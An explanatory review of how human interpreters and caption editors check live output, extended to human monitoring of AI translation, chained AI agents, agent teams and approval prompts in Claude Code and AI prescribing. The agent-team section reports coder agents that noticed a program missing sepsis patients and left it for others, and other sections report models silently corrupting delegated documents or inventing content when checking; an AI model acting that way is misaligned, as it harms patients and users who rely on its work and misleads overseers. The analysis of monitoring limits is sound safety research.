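Evaluators often score live captions with the NER model, which deducts 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard one and 1 for a serious one:

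accuracy = (words in the captions − points deducted) / words in the captions × 100%

The usual threshold for acceptable captions is 98%, so a 1,000-word passage can lose 20 points and still pass. That allows 80 minor errors or 20 serious ones.

Some respeakers also translate, listening in one language and dictating in another. Sandrelli compared their captions with the output of simultaneous interpreters at a 2015 conference in Rome, using four English speeches that both groups had translated into Italian. The captions lost more of the content, mainly through omissions, but errors that distorted the meaning were about as frequent in both. The respeakers had little experience of translating while dictating, and most of the interpreters had only just graduated, so the comparison doesn't show what experts could do. The respeakers had also added new words to the software's vocabulary beforehand,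 much as an interpreter's partner might write out the names on a conference programme.

### Editing automatic captions

As speech recognition improves, repeating every word becomes less worthwhile, and a person can correct the automatic text instead. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann tested live correction in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Sixty people without captioning experience, mostly computer science students, corrected captions for a ten-minute German science video in groups of three. The automatic transcript appeared word by word in a shared document, which all three could edit while the video played.

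Before editing, the transcript's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) was 9.3%. The groups lowered it to 6.2% on average, removing a third of the errors. The best group removed 44% and the worst 20%.

The video had 1,381 words, so each group began with about 128 errors and ended with about 86. On average, each editor removed 14 errors in ten minutes, while a new error appeared every five seconds. The Tokyo monitors corrected about two thirds of the errors in Japanese, but they were fluent in both languages and had far fewer errors to correct.

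The edits may have helped readers more than the one-third drop in word error rate indicates, because that measure gives a missing "the" the same weight as a missing "not". The editors also fixed 23% of the punctuation errors, although they were told to ignore punctuation, which suggests that they corrected whatever made the text hard to read. No readers rated the edited captions, but 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated prepared captions of the same video. They found captions with error rates of about 2% or 5% significantly easier to understand than those with about 10%.

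Extra time didn't help. In one arrangement, the three editors heard the sound with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds, so that later editors could catch what earlier ones had missed. These groups had an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 6.2% for groups without any delay. With only five groups in each arrangement, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. A few more seconds would help a booth partner who has one number to write down, but these editors had a constant backlog, and a delay doesn't change how fast errors arrive.

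The work also kept the editors from following the video. They answered an average of 4 questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who only watched it. Thirty-three editors said they couldn't follow the content at all. Someone reading for wrong words may therefore struggle to notice a well-formed sentence that contradicts what the speaker said a minute earlier.

### What readers lose by waiting

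An editor who corrects captions before they appear can keep errors from the audience, but this delays the text for everyone. Correcting them afterwards avoids the delay, but some people will already have read the error, and changes on the screen are distracting.

Thompson, Waller and colleagues measured how delay affects viewers' ratings of captions in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026). They showed clips from live American television to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, most of which were probably produced by human captioners, and others had automatic captions. Viewers saw each kind both in time with the speech and with a typical delay, and rated the quality from 1 to 7.

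| Captions | In time with the speech | With a typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 5.1 | 3.7 (usually 7 to 12 seconds) |
| Automatic | 5.2 | 4.8 (about 2 seconds) |

Without a delay, viewers rated the two about equally. The usual broadcast delay lowered ratings by 1.4 points, and by about two among hard-of-hearing viewers, who often listen as well as read. An editor who needs ten seconds would have to improve the text a lot to make up for the delay. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing users preferred quick verbatim captions to edited ones with a longer delay, though they still appreciated human editing if the delay was small.

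Which kind of caption scored better depended on the measure. The broadcast captions had a word error rate of 34%, twice that of the automatic ones, but a slightly better NER score (95.3% against 94.3%). Human captioners paraphrase and leave things out, and word error rate counts every changed or missing word. Neither NER score was good, and only 11 of the 70 broadcast captions and four of the 70 automatic ones reached an NER score of 98%.

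### The European Parliament comparison of 2022

A respeaker can also prepare a speech for machine translation. Korybski, Davitti and colleagues (2022), in *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking*, had professionals respeak three English speeches from the European Parliament in English, then ran the resulting text through eTranslation, the European Commission's translation engine. They compared the translations with transcripts of the Parliament's own interpreters. Two evaluators for each language scored both versions with a variant of the NER model that covers translation errors.

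| Language | Interpreters | Respeaking and machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Italian | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| French | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Polish | 98.7% | 98.6% |

In 12 comparisons (three speeches in four languages), the interpreters scored higher in six, respeaking with machine translation scored higher in five, and one was a tie. The gap is slightly larger in total points deducted, with 86 for the interpreters and 102 for respeaking with machine translation. The interpreters omitted more, and the translation engine made more style and grammar mistakes, most of them minor.

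The comparison favoured the machine in some ways. Korybski and colleagues used the best of four respeakers, and the engine translated a finished transcript, whereas the interpreters had to keep up with fast speakers. Nobody measured how late the translated captions would have appeared at a real session. The evaluators also knew which version they were scoring.

The method is attractive because one person who knows only English can serve every language. That person finishes sentences and removes stumbles for the translation engine, as a good pivot does for the other booths, but nobody checks the Spanish or Polish translations.

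In late 2020, Korybski and colleagues tried leading speech recognition systems on the same speeches and found too many errors to do without a respeaker. That has changed. In *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, Ioannidis (2026) made automatic transcripts of three English speeches from a Parliament session in November 2025 and had the commercial system DeepL translate the uncorrected transcripts into Greek. Of the 28 errors in the Greek, only two clearly came from the speech recognition. The two studies differed in speeches and language, but for clear parliamentary speech in English, most of what a person could usefully correct is now in the translation. Correcting it requires someone who knows both languages, and a separate person for each target language.

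### How good machine interpreting is now

The best machine interpreting systems are close to human interpreters in fidelity to the speaker's words. Lu and Fantinuoli (2025), in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, report that recent systems often match or surpass human benchmarks for accuracy, fluency and delay. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) cites a ByteDance release announcing a system with a delay of about three seconds, roughly the same as a human interpreter's. But Fantinuoli argues in *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) that such results create an "accuracy illusion", because systems that score well on benchmarks still give users a much worse experience than interpreters do.

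In Ioannidis's comparison, the Parliament's interpreter made almost 50 errors in 17 minutes and the machine made 28. The errors were of different kinds, so comparing the counts alone can mislead.

| Type of error | Interpreter | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong or shifted meaning | 8 | 10 |
| Terminology | 2 | 5 |
| Poor links between ideas | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong tone or form for the situation | 0 | 11 |

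Ioannidis judged four of the interpreter's errors and three of the machine's to be major. He did all the scoring himself and treated the interpreter's changes of tone as deliberate adaptation, which partly explains the zero in the last row. DeepL is a text translator and had the whole transcript before it started, so the machine's total is closer to a best case for the translation step than to a measurement of live machine interpreting.

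*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a live test in Warsaw in June 2025. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two students and two leading machine interpreting systems worked in parallel at an event that included a 40-minute lecture in English and questions in both Polish and English. The accredited interpreters made the fewest errors, followed by the students and then the machines. More of the machines' errors were major or distorted the meaning.

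The Warsaw test was harder than translating a finished transcript because it involved live speech, a two-way conversation and a different language. Developers have also released newer systems since. The two results are compatible if machines are now very good at translating a prepared speech but weaker when they have to keep track of a discussion. Korybski and colleagues traced some of the errors to a lack of memory for context.

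### Errors that sound right

A monitor's job depends on how the errors sound as well as how many there are. Human interpreters who lose track of what the speaker is saying often pause or leave a sentence unfinished, so a partner knows where to listen. A machine can deliver a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. The errors found in Warsaw and in the Greek comparison differ greatly in who could notice them.

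| Machine error | Who could notice it live |
|---|---|
| The voice reads out punctuation marks | Any listener |
| The output switches to another language | Any listener |
| A woman refers to herself in the masculine | Listeners who know who is speaking |
| An expression translated word for word | Listeners may find it odd, but need the original to repair it |
| A misheard word that fits the sentence | Someone who can hear and understand the original |
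| An ironic remark that comes out as plain courtesy | Someone who knows both languages and the situation |

The Greek comparison contains an example of the last kind. Tineke Strik, a member of the European Parliament, opened a speech about Hungary by saying she wished she could have thanked the Council, "but I'm sorry", and then thanked the commissioner for being there. The interpreter sharpened the contrast by thanking the Commission for being there "at least". The machine lost most of the reproach, but because it translated the words faithfully, a monitor who compared its output with the speech phrase by phrase would have found nothing to correct.

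Human interpreters also make errors that nobody can hear. A skilled interpreter may drop a clause and still sound fluent, and most of the interpreter's errors in Greek were omissions. The main difference for a monitor is which errors to listen for. A monitor used to working with human interpreters would listen for missing content and might pay too little attention to content that is present but wrong.

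At a rate of three major errors in 17 minutes, a half-hour turn would contain about five. To catch them all, a monitor would have to compare every sentence with the original.

### Supervision in courts, hospitals, parliaments and conferences

Official guidance generally calls for safeguards but leaves the details open. In its guidelines on interpreting in judicial proceedings, the Council of Europe accepts that AI tools may widen access to interpreting and asks courts to consider whether communication is clear and reliable, the procedure is fair and people know how the technology is being used. In Australia, the *Position Statement on AI in Translation Interpreting*, which Hlavac prepared in 2025 for the professional association AUSIT, builds on earlier guidance about the risks of unsupervised AI use and the role of the human practitioner.

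Cost, however, is a reason to employ fewer interpreters. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, and Murphy reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (2026) that it was considering AI to reduce the bill. If it saves money by not hiring someone who knows both languages, there may be nobody in the courtroom who can do what Itami did for Keenan's question about the emperor.

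Similar failures have already happened outside the courtroom. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post by the interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations, describes a case where a machine failed to convey the meaning of a police officer's question, and the evidence was later suppressed. The post also mentions an international broadcaster that dropped its AI translation service after a politically explosive mistake. These are horror stories selected by an opponent of the technology, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

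Companies that sell machine interpreting recommend human interpreters for hospitals and other sensitive settings. Acolad's *How to run multilingual meetings* tells customers to use a qualified interpreter when a meeting touches on healthcare or justice. Acolad's platform offers AI interpreting with a delay of under two seconds and can connect a human interpreter when needed. Boostlingo's *Guide to AI Interpreting Implementation* has a form for reviewing sessions afterwards, with fields for whether a human interpreter took over and whether the client understood.

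A human interpreter can take over from the machine, much as the Nuremberg monitors could replace a struggling interpreter. This works well when the machine is obviously failing, because a nurse can see that the patient looks confused and call an interpreter. But a nurse who doesn't know the patient's language has no reason to call one when the machine's translation is fluent but contains the wrong dose. Taking over also doesn't correct what the patient has already heard.

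The European Parliament began developing its own live transcription and translation tool in 2019, mainly so that deaf and hard-of-hearing people could follow its sessions. Di Nuovo (2023), in *An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation*, had four people mark errors in a prototype's output after the speeches were over. They often disagreed, even with written guidelines. In one French sentence, one annotator called two wrong function words major grammar errors, and another called them minor vocabulary errors. A live monitor would have to make such judgments in a second or two, and two monitors on the same channel might intervene at different points.

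According to *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (2026), also by rpstranslations, people hired as interpreters at two conferences read machine translations aloud from their screens. Colleagues in other booths became suspicious because the output came unusually late, repeatedly got names and places wrong, and garbled cultural references. In this second-hand account, the people reading made the machine output seem more credible without checking it, since the audience presumably thought it was getting professional interpreting.

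*Governing emerging technologies in the field of public sector interpreting*, a study of Norway's rules, distinguishes AI that supports an interpreter from AI that replaces one. The difference depends on how people use the software, which may be identical in both cases. An interpreter who glances at the screen for a number is using AI as support, but one who reads out every sentence on it has let AI replace them.

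None of these evaluations or deployments has shown what share of a machine interpreter's errors a bilingual monitor catches and corrects in time, which is the figure that matters most for live oversight. The caption editors' 33% is the nearest recent measurement. A bilingual monitor would probably face fewer errors than the caption editors did but find each one harder to notice.

### Software that checks the interpretation

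Software could in principle help by showing the monitor where to look. In *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting*, Wang and Wang cut 12 students' recordings into one-minute segments and compared automatic scores with those of two experienced raters. Scores from a language model that read transcripts had a correlation of 0.66 with the raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores from BLASER, a tool that works directly on the sound, reached 0.63. Several measures combined accounted for about 47% of the variation in the human scores.

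The scoring is good enough to pick out weak stretches of interpreting for review, but too slow and too vague to prompt a correction. When an error comes at the start of a segment, scoring doesn't begin until a minute later, and the score doesn't show which word was wrong. Shorter segments would bring the result sooner, but Wang and Wang cite earlier work in which the amount of context strongly affected how well a language model agreed with people.

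Other checkers compare whole systems. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with criteria that professional interpreters helped to develop, and reproduced human raters' ranking of several English-to-Chinese systems. An organiser could use that result to choose a system before an event, but not to identify a wrong figure during it.

In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o transcripts of English speeches and their Polish interpretations and had it look for individual errors. Two trained evaluators had already marked the errors and settled their disagreements with a professional interpreter. In early trials, the model found up to 85% of the omissions on the evaluators' list. It also found some errors that all three people had missed.

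The results got worse when the researchers repeated the task. Across the three speeches, the model found an average of 35% to 48% of the listed omissions, and in the worst cases fewer than 10%. It sometimes invented sentences that were in neither text. When one interpreter replaced a statement about type 2 diabetes with a vague reference to a "risk group", the model marked the health risk as correctly stated. ChatGPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

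The errors that only the model caught are more interesting than its average performance. A checker that misses many errors can still be useful, just as a second human monitor can, if it misses different ones from the first monitor. To get that benefit, the person has to check the software's reports, including the false ones, and Korybski and colleagues did not say how many real errors the model caught that the person had missed.

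ChatGPT-4o also worked on finished transcripts that people had checked and aligned. A live checker would have to wait for the speaker to finish the phrase and for the interpretation to follow a few seconds later, then transcribe and compare the two. The monitor would then need time to read the alert and decide whether it was right. Even if the software were instant, the warning would usually arrive after the audience had heard the error, so the monitor could only correct it afterward. Holding captions back for ten seconds would leave enough time, but Thompson and colleagues' viewers strongly disliked that kind of delay.

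## Errors in chains of AI systems

Machine interpreting often has its own relay, in which one program transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. AI agents form longer chains when each continues from another's text. Later systems inherit errors they can't detect, as Finnish interpreters do when they work from a colleague's rendering of a Czech speech. But engineers can often give a later system the original input, whereas the original speech would be useless to an interpreter who knows no Czech. If the systems are copies of one model, a checker may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks.

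### From a misheard word to a fluent sentence

A speech translation pipeline, or cascade, has two or three stages. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a translation program puts the text into another language, and a synthetic voice may then read it out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PiDA*, give an example from Vietnamese into English:

1. The speaker says that something breaks apart with little or no effect. The Vietnamese for "little" is *ít*.
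2. The recogniser writes *ích*, which sounds similar and means "useful".
3. The translation program receives the text without the sound, and writes "break up usefully or without effect".
4. A synthetic voice would read this out as smoothly as a correct translation.

To measure how much speech recognition errors harm translation, Nguyen and colleagues translated the same sentences from correct transcripts and from the output of two recognisers. They scored the English translations with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that match a human translation.

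| Input to the translation program | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, training with sound-alike errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 33.0 | 33.7 |
| Better recogniser | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| Weaker recogniser | 22.4 | 23.2 |

The better recogniser had a word error rate of about 9% on similar recordings, but its errors lowered BLEU by a fifth, partly because BLEU counts matching phrases and a single wrong word also breaks up the phrases around it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much editing each kind of recognition error adds to the translation. By their figures, one confused vowel in a 20-word sentence adds about one edit, and one missing word adds about 1.3, if the English is equally long. On that measure, the number of errors stays roughly the same from recognition to translation.

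For the last column, the translation program was trained on text in which some words had been replaced with similar-sounding ones. It then translated the example correctly, and regained about 30% of the BLEU points lost to the better recogniser's errors, but only 7% of those lost to the weaker one's. The program was in effect guessing from context, as relay-takers do.

Speech recognisers tend to make errors on the same items as interpreters. In the meetings that *OSynth* (2026) analysed, names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the discrepancies. A list of workplace jargon helped with names but helped less with numbers. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that 59% of the errors were substitutions, which leave no gap in the sentence. Insertions were rare, and many occurred because the system made the speech more grammatical than it was.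 That may help readers, but it also removes a clue that the system has misrecognised something.

### Pipelines and direct translation

A direct system translates from the audio without transcribing it first. In principle, this avoids errors inherited from speech recognition, and it keeps the tone of voice, which a transcript omits.

Pipelines have nonetheless compared well with other systems. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pipelines with four direct systems and six speech language models, which accept sound as well as text. The pipelines were the most reliable overall, though the best speech language models matched or beat them in some cases. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that pipelines also did best in the previous year's simultaneous translation competition.

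The speech model Whisper can translate speech into English by itself or write a transcript for another program to translate. On a standard test, it scored 84.8 when it translated alone and 92.6 when the language model Aya translated its transcript. The extra step helped because Aya is a much better translator than Whisper. Meeting organisers face the same choice between relay interpreting and a weaker direct interpreter. A single model that does both jobs well avoids this choice, and the speech language model Qwen3-Omni scored 93.5 on the same test.

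The result also depends on how hard the speech is to recognise. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that direct systems and models that accept audio consistently outperform pipelines for Nigerian languages, as would be expected if poor transcripts were holding the pipelines back. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), pipelines led by a wide margin on hesitant, broken speech, perhaps because the recogniser cleans up the stumbles, as a good pivot interpreter does.

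Newer designs do better than three-stage pipelines when the output is speech. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a speech language model scored 0.880 for the quality of its translations into English, compared with 0.852 for a pipeline. When translating out of English, the speech language model also sounded far more natural, scoring 4.3 against the pipeline's 2.7. Listeners may well find a natural voice more believable, whether or not the translation is right.

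### A hundred rounds of rewriting

A pipeline has only two or three links. Researchers have studied longer chains by having language models pass a message along, as in the children's game of telephone.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, translated into Thai and back, a court had fined a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same, but its currency and what it referred to had changed. Some interpreters who read numbers off a screen made the same kind of mistake.

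Texts that went through French, German or Dutch lost much less than those that went through Thai. In the hardest chain, each round passed the text through four other languages before returning it to English. Only about 5% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds, and about 4% after 100, so almost all the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or alter anything, preserved more of the facts, as did making the model's choice of words less random. With almost no randomness, a French chain lost a little in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because it had reached a wording that translated back into itself. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) similarly reports that a 15-agent rumour chain, which had seemed impressively accurate, lost its accuracy when it was rerun without the instruction to be accurate.

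Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at what texts drift towards. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property they fitted a line,

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

where I and s are constants estimated from the chains. If s lies between −1 and 1, running the chain again and again brings any text towards I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. With s at 0.2, for example, only a fifth of the initial difference between two texts is left after 50 steps. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and soon fell to almost nothing. Texts drifted less when the models had to rephrase them than when they had to continue them or take inspiration from them. A chain can therefore settle down because its texts have come to resemble what the model usually writes,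 which is no sign that the rest of the original is safe.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), claims that started out tentative had also lost their qualifications after 100 steps. Asking the last agent to prepare the text for a human reader raised the average number of surviving details only from 8.7 to 8.8.

Most of these models are small and old. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including the best of early 2026, on documents from 52 kinds of work, such as accounts and recipes. Each model made a change and then reversed it in a fresh session, so perfect editing would have restored the original. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged about 25% of the content on average.

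A formula that assumes the same proportional loss at every link fits these results badly. GPT 5.4's documents scored 71.5% for similarity to the originals after 20 edits. A constant rate of loss would have reduced the score to about 19% after 100 edits, but in a longer run it was still just under 60%. The loss slowed but did not stop. It was also uneven, because about 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points in one round trip. Someone who spot-checked a few edits could therefore easily have found nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, and a wrong entry in an account is harder to spot than a missing one.

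### Notes written from notes

Agents that work on long tasks often leave a summary for a successor. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested how well this works in 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents each played one short game and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough for the designer to state all of a world's rules.

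After eight games, most chains had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory had after four. Liu then varied what the agents could see. The table gives average scores for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten worlds where its chains had lost most.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the record of all games so far | 3.47 |
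| Each new agent reads the whole record, with no notes | 4.29 |
| One agent plays every game | 4.24 |

Changing agents did no harm, and writing each note from the previous one did more harm than the length of the note. Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for gpt-6-astra. These figures may overstate the benefit, because Liu picked the worlds with the largest losses, and some of those losses were probably due to chance. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol recovered about 61% of the loss. Asking for evidence or a more structured note did not produce a similar recovery.

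Later agents in the chains also rarely corrected errors on their own. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol contained a wrong rule, the next note repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. When a note left out a rule, the next note included it only 14% of the time, even though the next agent had played a game of its own.

A speech pipeline could use the same remedy by giving the translation program the sound as well as the transcript. This helps only if the program can make use of the sound. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) tested programs that mark errors in translated speech, and they did about half as well as people. Replacing the recogniser's transcript with a correct one improved most of their scores by no more than 3.6 points, so bad transcripts were not their main problem.

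### Teams of agents that check each other

Several agents can also work side by side and review one another's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within budget meant treating no more than 14 patients and missing at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which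 to give up.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, where a news recommender had to trade off page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. The size of a model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its size on the other.

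Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had one module to finish, and ordinary teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Some agents saw the problem and left it for somebody else. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender. Both figures are correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents tested the program.

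The table shows by how many percentage points several arrangements raised the safety score above an ordinary team's, with all five models pooled.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

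The safety lead was one of the coders, was responsible for the whole program, and had the authority to change any file. This worked well for three models on the sepsis task, but the results were uneven for the other two, and it barely helped with the recommender unless the team also had the specification.

Peer review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, and then told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the sepsis gap either. Hoza recommends something similar for pairs of sign language interpreters, but a pair may find it easier than a team of nine to share responsibility without each waiting for the others. The safety lead's role was more like Itami's at the Tokyo trial.

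The comparison with an interpreting booth is loose, because the teams were choosing between goals, while a booth partner listens for mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues also used the single agent's choice as the standard and tested models from only one company.

### Copies as checkers

All nine agents in each team were copies of the same model, so a reviewer might have missed whatever the coder missed. That can't be the main reason for the sepsis gap, because the same model did much better alone. It could find the problem but often didn't check for it when working in a team.

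Even when a copy does check another copy's work, shared blind spots could limit how much it adds. Two copies have had identical training, unlike two interpreters, who differ in native language, schooling and experience. The copies can give different answers because their prompts differ and their output is partly random, but both lack anything the model has never learned.

Liu's results suggest that even different models can do badly in the same puzzle worlds. Across these worlds, the losses of the two strongest models, both from OpenAI, had a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean that ordering the worlds by loss gave the same order for both models. Their losses were unrelated to those of the four weaker models. However, this may only mean that models of similar ability struggle with puzzles of similar difficulty. Liu also did not have any of the models check another's notes.

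Mixing models within a chain does not automatically help. When Mohamed and colleagues alternated two models at random in the Thai chains, the mixture kept more facts than the weaker model alone and fewer than the stronger one. But both models were rewriting the text, and neither was asked to compare it with the original. A test for shared blind spots would have pairs of copies of the same model and pairs of different models check text containing the same errors against the original.

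## Designing live human monitoring of AI output

Anyone who assigns a person to check AI output has to decide what that person sees, how long they have, and what they may do about an error. Interpreters have tried many such arrangements, but mostly with people checking other people, and psychologists have found that people check machines differently.

### Automation bias and routine approval

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted,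 students followed it about 65% of the time.

The interpreters in the SmarTerp tests followed wrong suggestions from the tool and also overlooked things it had missed. Warnings help only with the first kind of error. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the aid had missed.

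Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic thinks this kind of review can become a habit, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention. If ten of 1,000 requests would do damage, a user who approves 970 could have refused all ten or none of them. Measuring attention requires knowing how often users refuse the damaging requests.

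In auto mode, software decides which actions may go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, so an independent test would be more convincing. But the result is believable because it is easy to match manual reviewers who approve nearly everything.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent work has to step in when it goes wrong.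 Experienced users have in effect moved from granting permission to listening like a booth partner, and their interruptions can come too late. (The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.)

### Seeing the source

Like a relay-taker, a monitor who can't see the source can catch only implausible errors. A medical version of this problem arose in Utah, where a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record. A doctor who sees only what the patient told the software can question an odd answer, but can't know about a drug the patient forgot to mention.

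People who are given the source may still not use it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the aid. The order in which people see things may matter. A booth partner always hears the speaker first, and so has an idea of what the interpretation should be before it arrives. Many AI tools show the finished answer first and leave the user to look up the evidence. A doctor could instead look at the patient's photographs and choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, but this would lose much of the time saving that made the AI attractive.

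### Holding output back

A delay gives the monitor time to act before the audience sees an error. The formula for residual error shows how much this could be worth. Suppose that a system translates a half-hour speech into captions, and a monitor who knows both languages can edit them. The speech contains 1,000 items, and all the values here are invented:

- The system gets 5% of items wrong (e = 0.05).
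- The monitor notices 60% of the errors (d = 0.6), and 90% of timely edits are right (u = 0.9).
- The monitor needlessly edits 0.5% of the correct items (f = 0.005) and spoils 30% of those (h = 0.3).

If captions appear immediately, suppose the monitor can fix only 10% of the noticed errors before anyone reads them. With a ten-second delay, the share rises to 80%. Changing only this timely share, t, gives

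no delay: 0.05 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9) + 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 4.9%

ten-second delay: 0.05 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 3.0%

The audience reads about 30 wrong items instead of 49. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a more accurate system.

| System's own error rate | No monitor | Monitor, no delay | Monitor, ten-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
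| 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Without a delay, the monitor barely improves the first system and makes the second slightly worse. This result understates the monitor's value a little, because the formula doesn't count corrections made after people have read the caption, such as changing "40" to "14".

The delay helps only if the monitor can keep up with the errors. In this example the monitor notices about one error a minute, which leaves plenty of time to fix each one. The caption editors in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment faced a new error every five seconds, and extra time did not help them.

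Audiences also dislike delays, as Thompson and colleagues found with television captions. A ten-second delay might be tolerable in a lecture, but a nurse and a patient could hardly hold a conversation with one.

Agents are easier to delay, because most of their work has no live audience and only some of it needs to wait. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface look irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those needed approval, a person would get eight requests per 1,000 actions and might read them properly, though a person or a system would still have to identify those eight correctly.

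### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing AI prescribing in which a doctor's approval gradually stops being necessary. In October 2026, the state approved a Nolla Health service that uses AI to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their face. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

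| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients, until the pilot ends in October 2027 | Reviews a sample each week |

Acne is a sensible place to try this because the AI can only choose from preapproved treatments, severe cases and oral drugs are excluded, and a patient can stop using the wrong cream the next day. But the third stage does little to protect individual patients. If the doctors sampled one prescription in ten, they could catch at most a tenth of the errors. The sample helps estimate the error rate, so the state can tighten the review again if the rate rises.

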